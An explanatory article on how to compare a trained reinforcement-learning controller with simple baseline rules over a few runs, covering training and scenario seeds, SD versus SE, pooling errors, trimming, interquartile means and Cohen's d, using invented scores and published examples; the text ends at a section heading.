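# Comparing a learned control policy with simple rules over ten runs: effect sizes, variance and what small samples can support

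## What is being compared when a learned policy and a rule are each run ten times?

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program acts in an environment, usually a simulator, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Engineers have applied it to traffic lights, heating systems, power grids and robots. Most of these jobs already have a simpler, hand-written rule, so a paper that proposes a learned controller usually compares it with a rule or two. The researchers run each controller several times under random conditions and report the average result with some measure of spread.

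*Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) compares a learned traffic-light controller with two simple rules. The average vehicle was delayed by 27.22 seconds under the learned controller, 41.52 seconds under a vehicle-actuated rule, which adjusts the green light to the cars it detects, and 50.69 seconds under a fixed timetable. Each number is an average over five random seeds, and for every controller the spread across seeds was below 0.5% of the average. The result may well be decisive for that junction and that traffic, but what the small spread shows depends on what changed between seeds. It suggests that the training works reliably if the controller was trained from scratch for each seed, but if the seeds only changed the stream of cars for one finished controller, the result concerns that controller alone.

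### The parts of a comparison

A policy is any procedure that picks an action based on the current situation. A learned policy comes from training. A baseline rule is a hand-written controller, and it can be very short. While people are at home, the rule in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) raises the heating setpoint when a room falls more than 0.5 °C below the comfort band, and lowers the cooling setpoint when a room climbs more than 0.5 °C above it. While the home is empty, it heats only below 18 °C and cools only above 27 °C. The learned policies in the same study trained for 500,000 steps to do the same job from the same sensor readings.

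An episode is one pass through the task from start to finish. In *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of expressway on-ramps, an episode is three hours of simulated traffic after a 15-minute warm-up.

A score is the number that sums up how a policy did. In the expressway study it is throughput, about 15,600 vehicles under the plain feedback rule. The method used to get one score from a training run can matter. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) covers several methods, each trained with 50 seeds. Two of them were variants of DQN, a common learning algorithm. Over the last 20 of 501 checkpoints, a single DQN policy's result still typically varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points. Averaging the last few checkpoints gives a steadier score than using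 only the last one.

A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random draws, so running the program again with the same seed gives the same draws. A study of learned control has at least two kinds of seed. The training seed fixes the policy's starting state and the random choices it makes while learning. The scenario seed fixes the test conditions, such as when cars arrive. Each run is one independent repeat of the whole procedure being evaluated and yields one score.

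### Ten invented runs

The scores below are invented so that a reader can check every calculation by hand. In each run, the experimenter trains the policy from scratch with a new training seed, then tests both the policy and the rule under one new scenario seed. Scores are in points, and higher is better. Each run contributes one score per controller, whether a test has one episode or a hundred.

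| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 101 | 107 | 104 | 103 | 95 | 115 | 102 | 102 | 108 | 103 | 104 | 5.23 |
| Baseline rule | 96 | 104 | 99 | 101 | 92 | 108 | 100 | 97 | 103 | 100 | 100 | 4.47 |

The learned policy's ten scores add up to 1,040, so their mean is 1,040 / 10 = 104. The raw difference, the gap between the two means in the units of the task, is 4 points.

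The standard deviation (SD) measures how far single runs typically lie from their mean. For the learned policy the squared distances from 104 add up to 246. Divide by nine, one fewer than the number of runs, take the square root, and the result is 5.23. Eight of the ten learned scores lie within one SD of the mean. (Ten scores pin down an SD only loosely.)

The standard error (SE) measures the uncertainty of the mean and equals the SD divided by the square root of the number of runs. Here it is 5.23/√10 = 1.65 for the learned policy and 1.41 for the rule. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running such experiments, stresses that as runs accumulate, the SD approaches the true spread of the runs, while the SE shrinks towards zero.

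A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeats of the study, captures the true value 95% of the time. With ten runs, the usual interval is the mean plus or minus 2.262 standard errors. For the learned policy, that is 104 ± 3.7, or 100.3 to 107.7.

### One policy, or the method that makes policies

"The learned policy beat the rule" can refer to either of two questions: whether this particular trained policy is better than the rule (the policy question), or whether the training method reliably produces policies that are better than the rule (the method question). Patterson and colleagues compare a single trained program to an individual rat in a maze, and the algorithm that produced it, with all its settings fixed, to the rat's subspecies. Running one rat through the maze many times is not enough to judge the subspecies.

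A city that has one finished controller and wants to install it at one junction should ask the policy question. A researcher who proposes a new way of training, or a city that plans to train a separate controller for every junction, should ask the method question.

Answering the policy question requires only one policy but many test episodes. Suppose a policy's scores vary from episode to episode with an SD of 20 points. Its mean score has an SE of 20/√10 = 6.3 after 10 episodes, 2.0 after 100 and 0.63 after 1,000. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) contains a careful example of this kind of test. Every policy was tested on the same 100 held-out episodes, and the intervals come from resampling those episodes. The paper makes no claim about variance across training seeds, on the grounds that eight seeds are too few.

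Answering the method question takes many training runs, because the same code can produce very different policies. Patterson and colleagues attribute the variation to the random state in which a policy starts and the particular experience it then collects. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026), a study of flow control, includes three training runs of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on the flow around a rotating cylinder. Two runs ended 2.83% and 2.08% better than the uncontrolled flow and the third ended 4.30% worse, so a researcher who had trained only one policy might have reported any of these results.

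Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) published the score of every training run in *CausalNav*, and some of the spreads are very large. Their simplest task is CartPole, in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps. They trained one of their comparison methods, a transformer policy, ten times with ten different seeds. Averaged over 20 test episodes each, the ten policies scored between 9.8 and 494.9. The best one would do very well in a comparison of single policies, but the same method also produced three that could hardly balance the pole.

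A rule is not trained, so it has no training variation, and the policy question and the method question are the same for it. Benchmark tables therefore often give a spread for learned policies but only a single score for rules. In *LightSim* (2026), a traffic simulator, the policies trained with DQN scored −5.23 ± 0.79 per step over five training seeds, while a fixed timetable has the single score −13.94 and a rule called MaxPressure has the single score −24.60. Leaving out a rule's training spread is correct, but leaving out its spread across test conditions is correct only if those conditions never change. Where traffic arrives at random, the rule also needs repeated tests. Tuning a rule's thresholds on simulated data is something like training it once, and another round of tuning might have produced different thresholds.

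He and colleagues point out that a trained method's SD across runs includes variation from both training and the environment, while a fixed baseline's SD reflects the environment alone. In their throughput results over five runs, the feedback rule has an SD of 49 vehicles and an end-to-end learned policy has an SD of 181, although both faced the same five sets of random disturbances. The learned policy's mean was 86 vehicles higher, about one standard error of its own mean (181/√5 = 81).

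### What extra episodes and extra training runs each buy

The two kinds of variation combine in a simple formula. Suppose a researcher trains K policies and tests each on m fresh episodes. Each policy has a true average score of its own, and these averages scatter around the method's overall average with an SD of σ_train. Single episodes then scatter around their policy's average with an SD of σ_episode. The researcher's grand mean averages over K draws of the first kind and K × m draws of the second. The draws are independent, so their variances (squared SDs) add:

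$$\text{variance of the mean} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{K \times m}$$

The SE is the square root of this variance. For a rule, the first term is zero. The formula assumes that each policy gets its own test episodes. If all K policies face the same m scenarios, increasing K does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of scenarios.

Suppose the training SD is 4, the episode SD is 20, and the researcher trains the policy ten times and runs 100 episodes for each training run. The variance of the mean is then 16/10 = 1.6 from training plus 400/1,000 = 0.4 from episodes, which gives a total of 2.0 and an SE of 1.41. Training contributes four fifths of the variance, even though the episode SD is five times as large, because the mean averages over 1,000 episodes but only ten training runs.

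The table shows what happens when the researcher spends the same 1,000 test episodes differently.

| Training runs (K) | Episodes per run (m) | Training part | Episode part | SE of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 16 | 0.4 | 4.05 |
| 5 | 200 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.41 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.4 | 0.645 |

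With K fixed at ten, more testing cannot bring the SE below 4/√10, or about 1.26. Going from 100 episodes per policy to a million would reduce it by about a tenth. Doubling the number of training runs, with the total number of episodes unchanged, reduces it by more than a fifth. However, an extra training run may take hours or days, while an extra test episode may take seconds.

The top row has a single training run, so no averaging reduces the training variance. Some large benchmarks work this way because they use their computing to cover more settings. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods for moving traffic-signal policies from one simulator to another, across 33 settings and ten road networks, and each value in its main map of results comes from one run of the controller. A pattern that holds across many networks is somewhat protected from this variance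 because it rests on many cells, but the value in a single cell is not.

The formula also applies when "we ran each controller ten times" means that the researcher trained once and ran the finished policy for ten episodes. With the SDs above, the mean has an SE of 6.3 as an estimate of that policy's true average, and of √(16 + 40) = 7.5 as an estimate of the method's. The researcher can't calculate the larger figure from these data, because all ten scores come from one training run and their spread doesn't reflect variation between training runs.

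### Counting episodes as runs

Pooling all the test episodes and treating them as independent results understates the SE. In the worked example there are 1,000 episodes, each with a variance of 16 + 400 = 416, so pooling gives an SE of √(416/1,000), or about 0.645, which is less than half the correct 1.41. This is the SE in the bottom row of the table, where the researcher trains 1,000 separate policies and tests each one once.

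Pooling all the attempts understates the variance due to training. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) works out the algebra for a design with one more layer, in which each training seed is tested in several environments, with several attempts in each. The correct variance divides the seed term by the number of seeds, whereas pooling divides it by the total number of attempts. One of the paper's experiments had three seeds, 300 environments per seed and 15 attempts per environment, or 13,500 attempts in all, so pooling would have made the seed term 4,500 times too small. The paper avoids this by resampling in layers, starting with the seeds.

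Treating the 1,000 episodes as independent produces too many false positives. If a method's true average equals a benchmark value, a test that uses 0.645 as the SE and aims for a 5% false positive rate will report a difference about 37% of the time, because the mean's actual SE is 1.41. The 1,000 episodes carry about as much information as 208 independent ones (416 divided by 2.0).

Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey (2023), in *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning*, compared their method with two other learning methods on simulated tasks such as a swimming robot. They trained each method with ten seeds and tested each of the ten final policies for 100 episodes. They then counted every episode as a separate sample, running Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two means, on 1,000 returns per method. Every difference had P < 0.001. The Methods section describes the procedure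 openly, and the test is reasonable for comparing those particular policies, but it overstates the evidence about the training methods. This is a concern because the paper reports that one of the two rivals did well on the swimmer but varied a great deal from seed to seed. The overstatement may not matter much, since in other experiments, where each policy learns in one continuous attempt, they had only ten values per method to test and the reported differences still reached P < 0.001.

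More recent work often counts trained policies rather than test episodes. Zhang and colleagues use the seed as their unit of analysis because "episodes within a trained seed do not replace independent training replicates". They average the 20 test episodes of each trained policy into one number and compute SDs over the ten numbers, not over the 200 episodes. On CartPole, their method averaged 372 and its closest rival 384, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −102 to 78, so ten runs were too few to show which was better. *PAVE* (2026), a study of robot policies, follows the same principle. Some of its experiments test three trained policies on 100 trials each, and it gives the sample size as three.

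*PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for power-system control, uses five seeds with 10 to 50 test episodes each. Its intervals describe variation across seeds, but its significance tests use results matched by seed and episode, which can give 250 pairs from five seeds. If each seed is a separate training run, the 50 pairs within a seed share one trained policy and are not independent evidence about the method.

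He and colleagues had five runs per method, which they thought too few for a significance test, so they resampled their 300 test scenarios instead. This gave an interval of 408 to 574 vehicles for the margin over the closest rival, a learned hierarchical controller. They correctly describe the interval as a measure of whether the margin would hold up on a different draw of test scenarios. It does not cover a different draw of training runs, because the trained policies stay the same throughout the resampling. A rough interval computed from the published means and SDs of the five runs is wider, as expected, at about 350 to 640 vehicles, but it is still well above zero.

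Each run in the invented data includes a fresh training and contributes one score, so the scores can address the method question. The learned scores have an SD of 5.23, which includes both training and scenario variation, while the rule's SD of 4.47 includes only scenario variation. If both controllers responded to the scenarios in the same way, subtracting the variances (27.3 − 20.0 = 7.3) would put the training SD at about 2.7, though with ten runs that is little better than a guess. The scores provide almost no evidence on the policy question. The policy from run 6 had the best score of the ten, 115, but the rule also had its best score in run 6, 108, so part of that 115 is probably due to an easy scenario. Anyone who wanted to install that policy would have to test it again on many episodes that were not used to choose it.

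## What do the mean and standard deviation of ten runs show?

A results table would probably show the learned policy's ten scores as "104 ± 5.2", where 104 is the mean and 5.2 is the SD. A reader can't tell from the ± sign that 5.2 is the SD, because researchers also use the sign for other quantities.

### What the ± can stand for

Researchers usually report the SD, the SE or the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, and they also draw any of these as error bars on a plot. For the invented data, the three values are as follows.

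| Quantity after the ± | Learned policy | Baseline rule | Do the ranges overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD | 104 ± 5.2 (98.8 to 109.2) | 100 ± 4.5 (95.5 to 104.5) | Yes |
| SE | 104 ± 1.7 (102.3 to 105.7) | 100 ± 1.4 (98.6 to 101.4) | No |
| 95% interval | 104 ± 3.7 (100.3 to 107.7) | 100 ± 3.2 (96.8 to 103.2) | Yes |

All three rows come from the same twenty scores, yet a plot with SE bars makes the gap look much cleaner than a plot with SD bars. A reader who knows which quantity is on the page can convert it. At ten runs the SE is the SD divided by 3.16, and the 95% interval extends 0.72 SDs on each side of the mean. One SE on each side is also a confidence interval, but a weak one, which captures the true mean only about 66% of the time. (Whether bars overlap is a poor test of a gap anyway, especially here, where both controllers faced the same scenarios.)

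A city that will train a separate controller for every junction needs the standard deviation, because each junction gets one run. A researcher who says that a method is better on average needs the standard error or the confidence interval. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) plotted all of these for the same sets of 100 runs in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The standard error bars and confidence intervals covered only a small part of the range of scores, and they call it a misuse to present either as a measure of variation.

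The meaning of ± can also change within a single paper. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model rewrites the code of learning algorithms. In its main results table, ± is the SD across training seeds, and in a later table it is the SD across tasks, as the captions explain. The seed SDs are "population" SDs, which divide by the number of runs instead of one fewer. For the learned policy's ten scores, the population SD is 4.96 instead of 5.23, which is 5% smaller. With three runs, the number *RLDiscover* has for most tasks, it is 18% smaller.

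### How uncertain the SD is

Another ten runs would give a different SD. If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), it is possible to work out how different. Write s for the observed SD and σ for the true one. The squared distances of the ten scores from their mean add up to 9s². Divided by σ², that sum behaves like the sum of nine squared draws from a standard normal distribution, which statisticians call a chi-squared variable with nine degrees of freedom. (There are nine and not ten because the mean came from the same scores.) Such a variable lies between 2.70 and 19.02 in 95% of cases, so

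$$2.70 \le \frac{9s^2}{\sigma^2} \le 19.02 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s\sqrt{\frac{9}{19.02}} \le \sigma \le s\sqrt{\frac{9}{2.70}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 0.69\,s \le \sigma \le 1.83\,s$$

The learned policy's observed SD of 5.23 is compatible with a true SD from about 3.6 to 9.5, and the rule's observed SD of 4.47 with one from about 3.1 to 8.2. These ranges largely overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that the learned policy is more erratic than the rule. With ten runs in each of two independent groups, one SD has to be about twice the other before the standard test finds a significant difference at the 5% level.

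### Failures that ten runs miss

All of this assumes that scores follow a normal curve. Suppose instead that 95% of training runs turn out like the ones in the table, with a mean of 104 and an SD of 5.2, and the other 5% collapse and score 20. The method's true average is then 0.95 × 104 + 0.05 × 20 = 99.8, slightly below the rule's 100, and its true SD is about 19.

The chance that ten runs include no collapse is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. So in about six studies out of ten, the experimenter would report a mean and SD of something like 104 ± 5.2 and see no sign of a problem. The 95% interval for the mean, 100.3 to 107.7, would exclude the true mean of 99.8, and the interval for the SD, 3.6 to 9.5, would exclude the true SD of 19.

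An experimenter needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05. The table shows how both problems shrink with more runs.

| Runs | 95% interval for the true SD, as a multiple of the observed SD (normal scores) | Chance of seeing no failure when 5% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 86% |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 77% |
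| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 60% |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 | 36% |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 21% |
| 59 | 0.85 to 1.22 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 | 0.6% |

Patterson and colleagues ran DQN ten times on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, and computed several confidence intervals for the mean. They also estimated the true mean much more accurately from 250 runs. The average of the ten runs was far too high, and four of the intervals missed the true mean. DQN's scores had a long tail, with about 5% of runs scoring very badly. All ten runs in the sample happened to be good, so the sample overstated the average and understated the variation.

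The sample Bernstein interval did contain the true mean, but it assumes very little about the shape of the scores and is therefore wide. Here it covered most of the values the mean could possibly take. Patterson and colleagues needed as many as 1,000 runs to tell DQN from an alternative algorithm with Bernstein intervals. They needed 30 with bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed runs many times. But the bootstrap had also failed at ten runs, since resampling ten good runs can't produce a bad one. About 20 runs were enough to show the true variation and give accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 were enough for an accurate average.

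Those two numbers are specific to that example and are probably a little optimistic as a general rule. If 5% of runs fail, 20 runs still have a 36% chance of including no failures.

Non-normal scores seem to be common. Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO and SAC, another standard learning algorithm, 100 times each on 59 simulated robot tasks. They ran a normality test on each set of 100 scores, and only about 32% of the sets passed. Most of the rest were lopsided or had two peaks. Ten scores are rarely enough for such a test to detect these departures from normality.

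### Scores with two peaks

Some training methods either solve the task or fail completely, and mean ± SD describes their results badly. Suppose a share p of runs fails and scores 0, and the rest succeed and score 1. The mean is 1 − p and the SD is √(p(1 − p)). Whenever fewer than half the runs fail, the mean minus one SD is above 0, so the band leaves out every failure. With 30% failures, the summary is 0.70 ± 0.46, and the lower end of the band is 0.24. Tanaka and Mahmood found this on a pendulum swing-up task, where about 30% of the PPO runs failed with scores near zero and the band of one SD around the mean did not reach them.

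Li and colleagues published a clear example with ten runs per program. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. It loses a point per step, and the episode ends after 200 steps, so a score of −200 means the car never reached the top. Their baseline, a standard DQN, scored −200 on all ten seeds. The rewritten program also scored −200 on two seeds. On the other eight, the car reached the top, with scores from worst to best of −153.9, −141.2, −134.7, −128.8, −124.8, −124.4, −120.7 and −120.6.

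The results table gives −144.9 ± 29.2, a range from −174 to −116 that includes neither of the two failed runs. "Eight of ten runs succeeded, with an average of −131 when they did" takes one more line but describes the results much better.

The baseline's summary is −200.0 ± 0.0 because every run hit the 200-step limit, so the SD of zero is not evidence of reliability. Patterson and colleagues tested another algorithm on Mountain Car with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps and found that short limits raise the average score and greatly understate the variation, because they cap how low a bad run can score. The program's SD of 29.2 would also be larger under a longer limit, unless its two failed runs would have reached the top soon after step 200.

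Li and colleagues moved this task to ten seeds because three had misled them. An earlier draw of three seeds caught two failures and gave the same program an average of −178.6. If the true failure rate is 20%, three runs will include at least two failures about 10% of the time, so this was unlucky but not strange. (They had also picked the program as the best of many candidates, which creates a bias of its own and needs separate treatment.)

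Sometimes the mean and standard deviation alone are enough to suspect that they summarize the runs poorly. In the same paper, a rewritten program for CartPole has a summary of 451.2 ± 69.0, so one standard deviation above the mean is 520, although the maximum score is 500. The three scores were 500, 500 and 353.6. On a task where a robot arm has to pick up and place an object, the summary is 964.7 ± 1,359.5. The scores were 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, so no run was near the mean. Li and colleagues describe this program as one that "sometimes trains".

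A second peak can also lie at higher returns than the main one. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car and got a mean return of about −425, but the most likely result for a single agent was −450, and a minority reached about −250.

### Dropping the best and worst runs

Researchers can respond to an awkward run by leaving it out of the summary. *FARL* (Jin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that designs the whole training set-up for a task, and compares it with rivals including one called LiMEN. In one task, Ant, a simulated four-legged robot has to travel as far forward as it can. When both systems could use the benchmark's expert-designed rewards, LiMEN's result was 144.2 ± 4.7 metres.

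They received the figure in that form. It comes from six training seeds, after removing the lowest and highest, averaging the middle four and taking the population SD of those four. Jin and colleagues marked the entry as trimmed and gave the ordinary version in an appendix. The result is 144.23 ± 4.65 with trimming and 142.85 ± 10.91 with all six seeds and the sample SD. The trimmed mean is about 1% higher, but its SD is less than half as large. Most of that drop in the SD comes from removing the two runs, and only a little from dividing by n instead of n − 1. The published numbers imply that the removed runs travelled about 125 and 156 metres, so neither failed badly.

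The ranking stays the same, because FARL's own design averaged 281.1 ± 74.4 metres over seven untrimmed seeds. But a reader comparing the methods' consistency would conclude that LiMEN's spread is 16 times smaller, when it is about 7 times smaller like for like.

The same treatment also shrinks the SD of the invented scores. Dropping the learned policy's 95 and 115 and taking the population SD of the other eight changes 104 ± 5.2 to 103.8 ± 2.3. Trimming removes the scores furthest from the middle, which contribute most to the SD, so it makes almost any method look steadier.

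### The interquartile mean

The interquartile mean (IQM) is a more principled kind of trimming. It discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. When the number of runs is not divisible by four, a common convention is to round down the number discarded at each end. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) follows this convention, dropping the two best and two worst of nine seeds and averaging the middle five.

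With ten runs, the same convention keeps the middle six scores. The learned policy's are 102, 102, 103, 103, 104 and 107, which average 103.5, and the rule's average 100. The gap in interquartile mean (IQM) is 3.5 points instead of 4.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, argued for using the interquartile mean (IQM) on benchmarks of many tasks, where researchers usually reported the mean or median across tasks. A few tasks with very high scores can dominate the mean, while a method could score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing its median. The median is also noisy. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games, they found that establishing a 25% improvement by the median took about 25 runs per game, and a 10% improvement took about 100. The IQM needed fewer runs and gave much narrower confidence intervals.

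The interquartile mean (IQM) pools every run on every task before trimming. Ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores, of which the IQM discards the lowest 65 and the highest 65. Many of the discarded scores will come from games that are very easy or nearly impossible for every method, and these give little evidence of which method is better.

Applied to ten runs on one task, the interquartile mean (IQM) discards the lowest scores, and Patterson and colleagues object that these may be real failures of the algorithm. They saw rare catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. In Lunar Lander some agents flew off into space, and in Cliff World a few learned to jump off the cliff. They argue that leaving those agents out ignores the algorithm's shortcomings. They add that the IQM is most useful across collections of environments and that its proposers told them this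 was the original intention, so the two groups disagree less than it first appears.

The IQM can leave out every failed run. In the MountainCar data, the two failures, at −200, are the lowest of the ten scores. The IQM of ten runs drops the two lowest scores, so it excludes both failures and comes to −134.6. A program that failed on no seeds could have the same IQM. In the invented data, the two lowest learned scores could both be zero and the IQM would still be 103.5.

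*SUN* (2026) compares methods that explore mazes. One version of its own method ranks second by the interquartile mean (IQM) but fifth by the median, because it collapses on some seeds of the two hardest mazes. The paper gives this as a reason to prefer the IQM, which reports typical performance. That is defensible for a benchmark ranking, but someone who has to train a controller once and install it would care more about the collapses.

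*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained agents with ten seeds, and on the hardest setting 40% of the runs scored near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80. The paper rightly calls mean ± SD the wrong summary here and reports an interquartile mean (IQM) of 0.56 instead, but that is no better, because almost no run would score 0.56. The IQM averages the middle six scores, here two low and four high, which gives (2 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.80)/6 = 0.56. A formal test for a second peak gave only p = 0.07, even with peaks that far apart, so ten runs can easily be too few to prove a pattern that is obvious on a plot.

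### A range for single runs

A tolerance interval is a more direct answer to the city's question than the SD. It is a range that contains a stated share of all future runs, say 90%, with a stated confidence, say 95%. Patterson and colleagues recommend it because it works however the scores are distributed. For a 90% share, the method starts with the 5th and 95th percentiles of the observed scores, then widens that range to allow for the number of runs. The extra width disappears as the number of runs grows.

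Ten runs are too few for the 90% version without assumptions about shape. The widest range that the scores themselves can supply runs from the lowest to the highest, here 95 to 115. The chance that the range of n runs covers at least a share β of all future runs is

$$1 - n\beta^{\,n-1} + (n-1)\beta^{\,n}$$

With ten runs, we can be only 26% confident that the range from the lowest to the highest score covers at least 90% of future runs (β = 0.9). Reaching 95% confidence takes 46 runs, and Patterson and colleagues used 50 for their example. With ten runs and 95% confidence, the range of 95 to 115 covers at least about 60% of future runs. If the scores are normally distributed, the experimenter can use the mean and SD to calculate a range that covers at least 90% of future runs with 95% confidence. That range is 104 ± 2.84 × 5.23, or about 89 to 119, which is far wider than the 98.8 to 109.2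 that "104 ± 5.2" suggests.

Tanaka and Mahmood consider tolerance intervals needlessly complicated and prefer the plain range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. With their 100 runs, this simplification loses little. With ten runs it is misleading, because the percentiles have to be interpolated between the two lowest scores and between the two highest. For the learned policy, the usual interpolation gives 97.7 to 111.9, which is narrower than the full range of the ten scores.

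### Plot all ten scores

Ten runs are few enough to show every score before summarising them. The learned policy's scores, in order, are 95, 101, 102, 102, 103, 103, 104, 107, 108 and 115. A good plot has a column of dots for each controller, with tied scores shifted sideways so that both are visible, and the mean and its 95% interval drawn beside the dots. The caption should identify the interval. Thin lines can join the two scores from each run, since both controllers faced the same scenario.

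Such a plot would show that the learned policy's scores form a single cluster with one high and one low score, and that MountainCar has eight successes and two failures. It can't show a failure that didn't happen in these ten runs, so it doesn't solve the 60% problem.

Agarwal and colleagues urge researchers to publish the results of every run so that others can reanalyse them. The MountainCar calculations above were possible only because Li and colleagues did this. When a study has too many tasks to plot each run as a dot, Agarwal and colleagues suggest a curve showing the share of runs above each score. In the invented data, for example, nine of the ten learned scores are above 100, against four of the ten for the rule.

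The plot should also include runs that crashed or diverged. Patterson and colleagues warn against deleting such a run or repeating it with a new seed. They note that laboratories do exclude rats that repeatedly fail in a water maze, but in that case biologists have identified genes that cause the poor performance. A reinforcement learning researcher usually has no such explanation for a diverged run, which may be the first evidence that the training settings are too aggressive.

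## What does Cohen's d say about the gap?

In the invented data, the learned policy beat the rule by 4 points. A reader who doesn't know what a point is worth can't tell whether that is a lot. Cohen's d, which takes its name from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, swaps the units of the task for the spread of the scores. It is the raw difference divided by the pooled SD of the two groups:

$$s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2 + (n_2-1)s_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}} = \sqrt{\frac{246+180}{18}} = 4.86, \qquad d = \frac{104-100}{4.86} = 0.82$$

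246 and 180 are the sums of the squared distances of each controller's scores from that controller's mean. With a d of 0.82, the two means are 0.82 SDs apart.

### Four values from the same scores

Statisticians have proposed several other ways to standardise a gap. Most of them change the number on the bottom of the fraction.

| Version | What the 4 points are divided by | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d | Pooled SD, 4.86 | 0.82 |
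| Hedges' g | Pooled SD, then multiplied by 0.958 | 0.79 |
| Glass's Δ | The rule's SD only, 4.47 | 0.89 |
| Paired d | SD of the ten differences, 1.63 | 2.45 |

In small samples, Cohen's d overestimates the true value on average because the observed SD is more often too low than too high. Larry Hedges showed that multiplying d by about 1 − 3/(4ν − 1) removes this bias, where ν is the total number of scores minus two. The factor is 0.958 with ten runs per controller (ν = 18), 0.90 with five and 0.80 with three. Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau (2018) compared the formulas by simulation in *A review of effect sizes and their confidence intervals, Part I*. They recommend always applying the correction, although it hardly matters above about 20 scores per group, and warn that some authors write "Hedges' g" for the uncorrected value.

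Glass's version of d uses only the baseline group's standard deviation (SD). *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013), a guide for psychologists, recommends it when the two groups' SDs differ substantially, for example because the treatment changed the spread as well as the mean. This is often true of learned control, because training adds variation that a simple rule doesn't have.

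The paired version of Cohen's d uses the difference within each run. In the invented data these differences are 5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 7, 2, 5, 5 and 3, with a mean of 4 and an SD of 1.63. The SD is small because both controllers faced the same scenario in each run, so a hard scenario lowered both scores and the subtraction cancels that effect. The correlation r between the two controllers' scores is 0.96. When the two SDs are equal, the paired value is d/√(2(1 − r)), so it exceeds d whenever r is above 0.5.

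Researchers disagree about whether the larger number is a fair description. Lakens explains that some consider the paired value an overestimate, since the correlation makes an effect easier to detect but no bigger, while others think a more powerful design should produce a larger value. The first view seems right for comparing controllers, because the city gains the same 4 points either way. Lakens generally recommends dividing by the average of the two SDs instead, which here gives 0.82 again. The paired value is still useful for planning another paired study.

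According to *Mean Differences*, an online guide to effect-size formulas, researchers very often don't identify the type of d they report. Using population SDs by mistake gives a d of 0.87 for the invented data, and mistaking the SEs in a results table for SDs gives 2.60. So "d = 2.5" after ten runs, with no type given, could mean a gap of 2.5 pooled SDs, a gap a third of that size in a paired analysis, or a mistake.

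### How uncertain d is

The usual approximation for the standard error of d is

$$\text{SE}_d = \sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2}{n_1 n_2} + \frac{d^2}{2(n_1+n_2)}} = \sqrt{\frac{20}{100} + \frac{0.676}{40}} = 0.47$$

and the 95% interval is d ± 1.96 × SE. Recent papers still use this formula, for example *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a study of language models. For the invented data the interval is 0.82 ± 0.91, or about −0.1 to 1.7.

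The first term under the root reflects the uncertainty of the two means, and the second reflects the uncertainty of the SD. With ten runs each, the first term alone makes the SE at least 0.45, so the interval is wide for any d.

Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau checked seven published formulas against the exact variance. For groups of 3 to 20, this one understated the variance by about 19% on average. They prefer an interval based on the noncentral t distribution, the distribution a t statistic follows when there is a real difference. On the invented data, that method also gives about −0.1 to 1.7, so the choice of method makes almost no difference here.

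Lakens gives an example with ten film ratings per group, where d is 1.13 and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 2.06. He concludes that "we hardly have any idea of how large the difference is". Most comparisons of ten runs are similarly imprecise. With ten runs per policy, an observed d of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to 1.4.

Some researchers turn to effect sizes because they have too few runs for a significance test. *Debate2Create* (2025), a study of automated robot design with three seeds per method, treats Hedges' g as its primary summary on the grounds that it is more informative than a p-value at that sample size. But when both groups have n runs, d equals the t statistic multiplied by √(2/n). Once the number of runs is fixed, d contains the same evidence as t and no more. The paper counts g above 2 as a sign of consistent differences across seeds. With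 three seeds, a g of 2 corresponds to a d of 2.5, and the usual formula gives an interval of about 0.4 to 4.6. (The paper does sensibly send readers to the per-seed scores.)

### Where "small", "medium" and "large" come from

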